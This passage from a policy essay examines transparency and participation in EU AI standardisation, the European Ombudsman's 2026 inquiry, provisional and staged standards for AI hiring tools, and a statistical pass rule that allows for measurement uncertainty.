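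The Commission defends expert committees mainly because they need people who build AI systems. Members of the Commission's own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude the companies with much of the technical knowledge. Companies are also the main users of the standards. The Commission argues that a bad draft has no legal effect, because anyone can comment during the public enquiry and a standard counts as EU law only after the Commission has reviewed and cited it.

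This is a good reason to include industry on the committee, but not to keep the public from knowing who its members are. A company's engineer can contribute just as much if the committee publishes who employs them. The Commission says that disclosing working documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the standards bodies' code of conduct forbids participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. Publishing a membership list, along with minutes that don't attribute remarks, would show outsiders which interests were represented while still protecting frank discussion.

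The promise of a strict review also needs scrutiny. The Commission's checklist calls for standards that leave no room for arbitrary choices, and for reproducible tests that show compliance objectively. Officials applied it to all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements. Applied literally, the checklist would be hard to reconcile with a risk management standard that lets each provider decide what risk is acceptable.

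In April 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission whether it had the legal means to require more openness, and pointed out that the Court has not decided whether the public interest in finished standards extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November with no finding of maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to involve civil society more (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

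The European Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. This request was the headline of her 27 November announcement of the outcome. It doesn't bind the standards bodies, which are private organisations, so its effect depends largely on how hard the Commission presses them.

The speed of the work affects who can take part. The small drafting group that CEN-CENELEC requested in October 2025 leaves little room for newcomers, but slower work favours organisations that can pay someone to attend for years. The Commission acknowledges that this is difficult for consumer, environmental and trade union groups, even with EU funding. The trade union confederation ETUC receives about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not only on AI.

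### Provisional standards

A committee can publish early without treating its first attempt as final. ISO already has a format for this, the publicly available specification, which lasts at most six years before ISO must turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it. An expiry date alone may not achieve much, because companies that have built their procedures around a document will want the committee to renew it. The committee could instead make renewal depend on evidence. For example, a test for hiring tools could lapse unless several laboratories had run it on the same tools and published how much their results differed.

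Expiry is harder for a harmonised standard because companies rely on the presumption of conformity that comes with it. If that presumption ended overnight, a company could lose its easiest proof of compliance without having changed its product. A transition period would help. EU law also lets the Commission restrict a standard's citation instead of withdrawing it if a member state or the Parliament formally objects, so that following the standard no longer proves compliance on the disputed point.

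Requirements can also tighten as methods improve. For a hiring tool, the stages might look like this.

| What the standard requires | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|
| Common definitions of errors, test logs and a count of applicants screened | Providers record the same kinds of error in comparable ways |
| A specified test, with both kinds of error and their margins reported | Laboratories get similar results on the same tools |
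| A provisional limit on wrongful rejections | Test results predict rejections in real hiring |
| A binding limit with a date for review | New evidence at each review |

Providers would have some reason to delay the move to a limit, so the committee would need to set itself deadlines to either advance or explain publicly why it can't.

The pass rule itself can reward better measurement if a tool has to meet the limit after allowing for uncertainty. Let *m* be the measured share of qualified applicants that a tool rejects, *n* the number of qualified applicants in the test, and *s* the typical variation between laboratories. The tool passes a limit *L* if

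*m* + 1.96√(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *s*²) ≤ *L*.

Suppose the limit is 10% and the tool rejects 7% of 400 qualified applicants. If laboratories agreed perfectly, the rejection rate plus its margin of uncertainty would be 9.5%, and the tool would pass. If their results typically varied by two percentage points, the total would be 11.6%, and the tool would fail. Even testing an unlimited number of applicants would only lower that total to 10.9%. If agreeing on clearer instructions halved the variation between laboratories, testing 1,000 applicants would be enough for the tool to pass. Providers would then have a commercial reason to pay for the comparisons between laboratories that AI testing lacks.

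Under this rule, however, good tools will fail while the method is poor, and small companies will find it hardest to pay for improvements. A committee could soften this by reporting the result without enforcing the limit for the first few years. The rule also provides no basis for the 10% figure, so someone accountable to the public still has to choose it.

The easiest improvement is to state on each certificate what it doesn't cover. A certificate for EN 18286 could say that the auditor examined the company's procedures, that nobody outside the company tested the product, and that the company set its own accuracy limits. An employer comparing two hiring tools could use that information. Job applicants will probably never see the certificate, just as PIP's patients had little reason to read the certifier's paperwork, so the warning protects them only if the employer acts on it.
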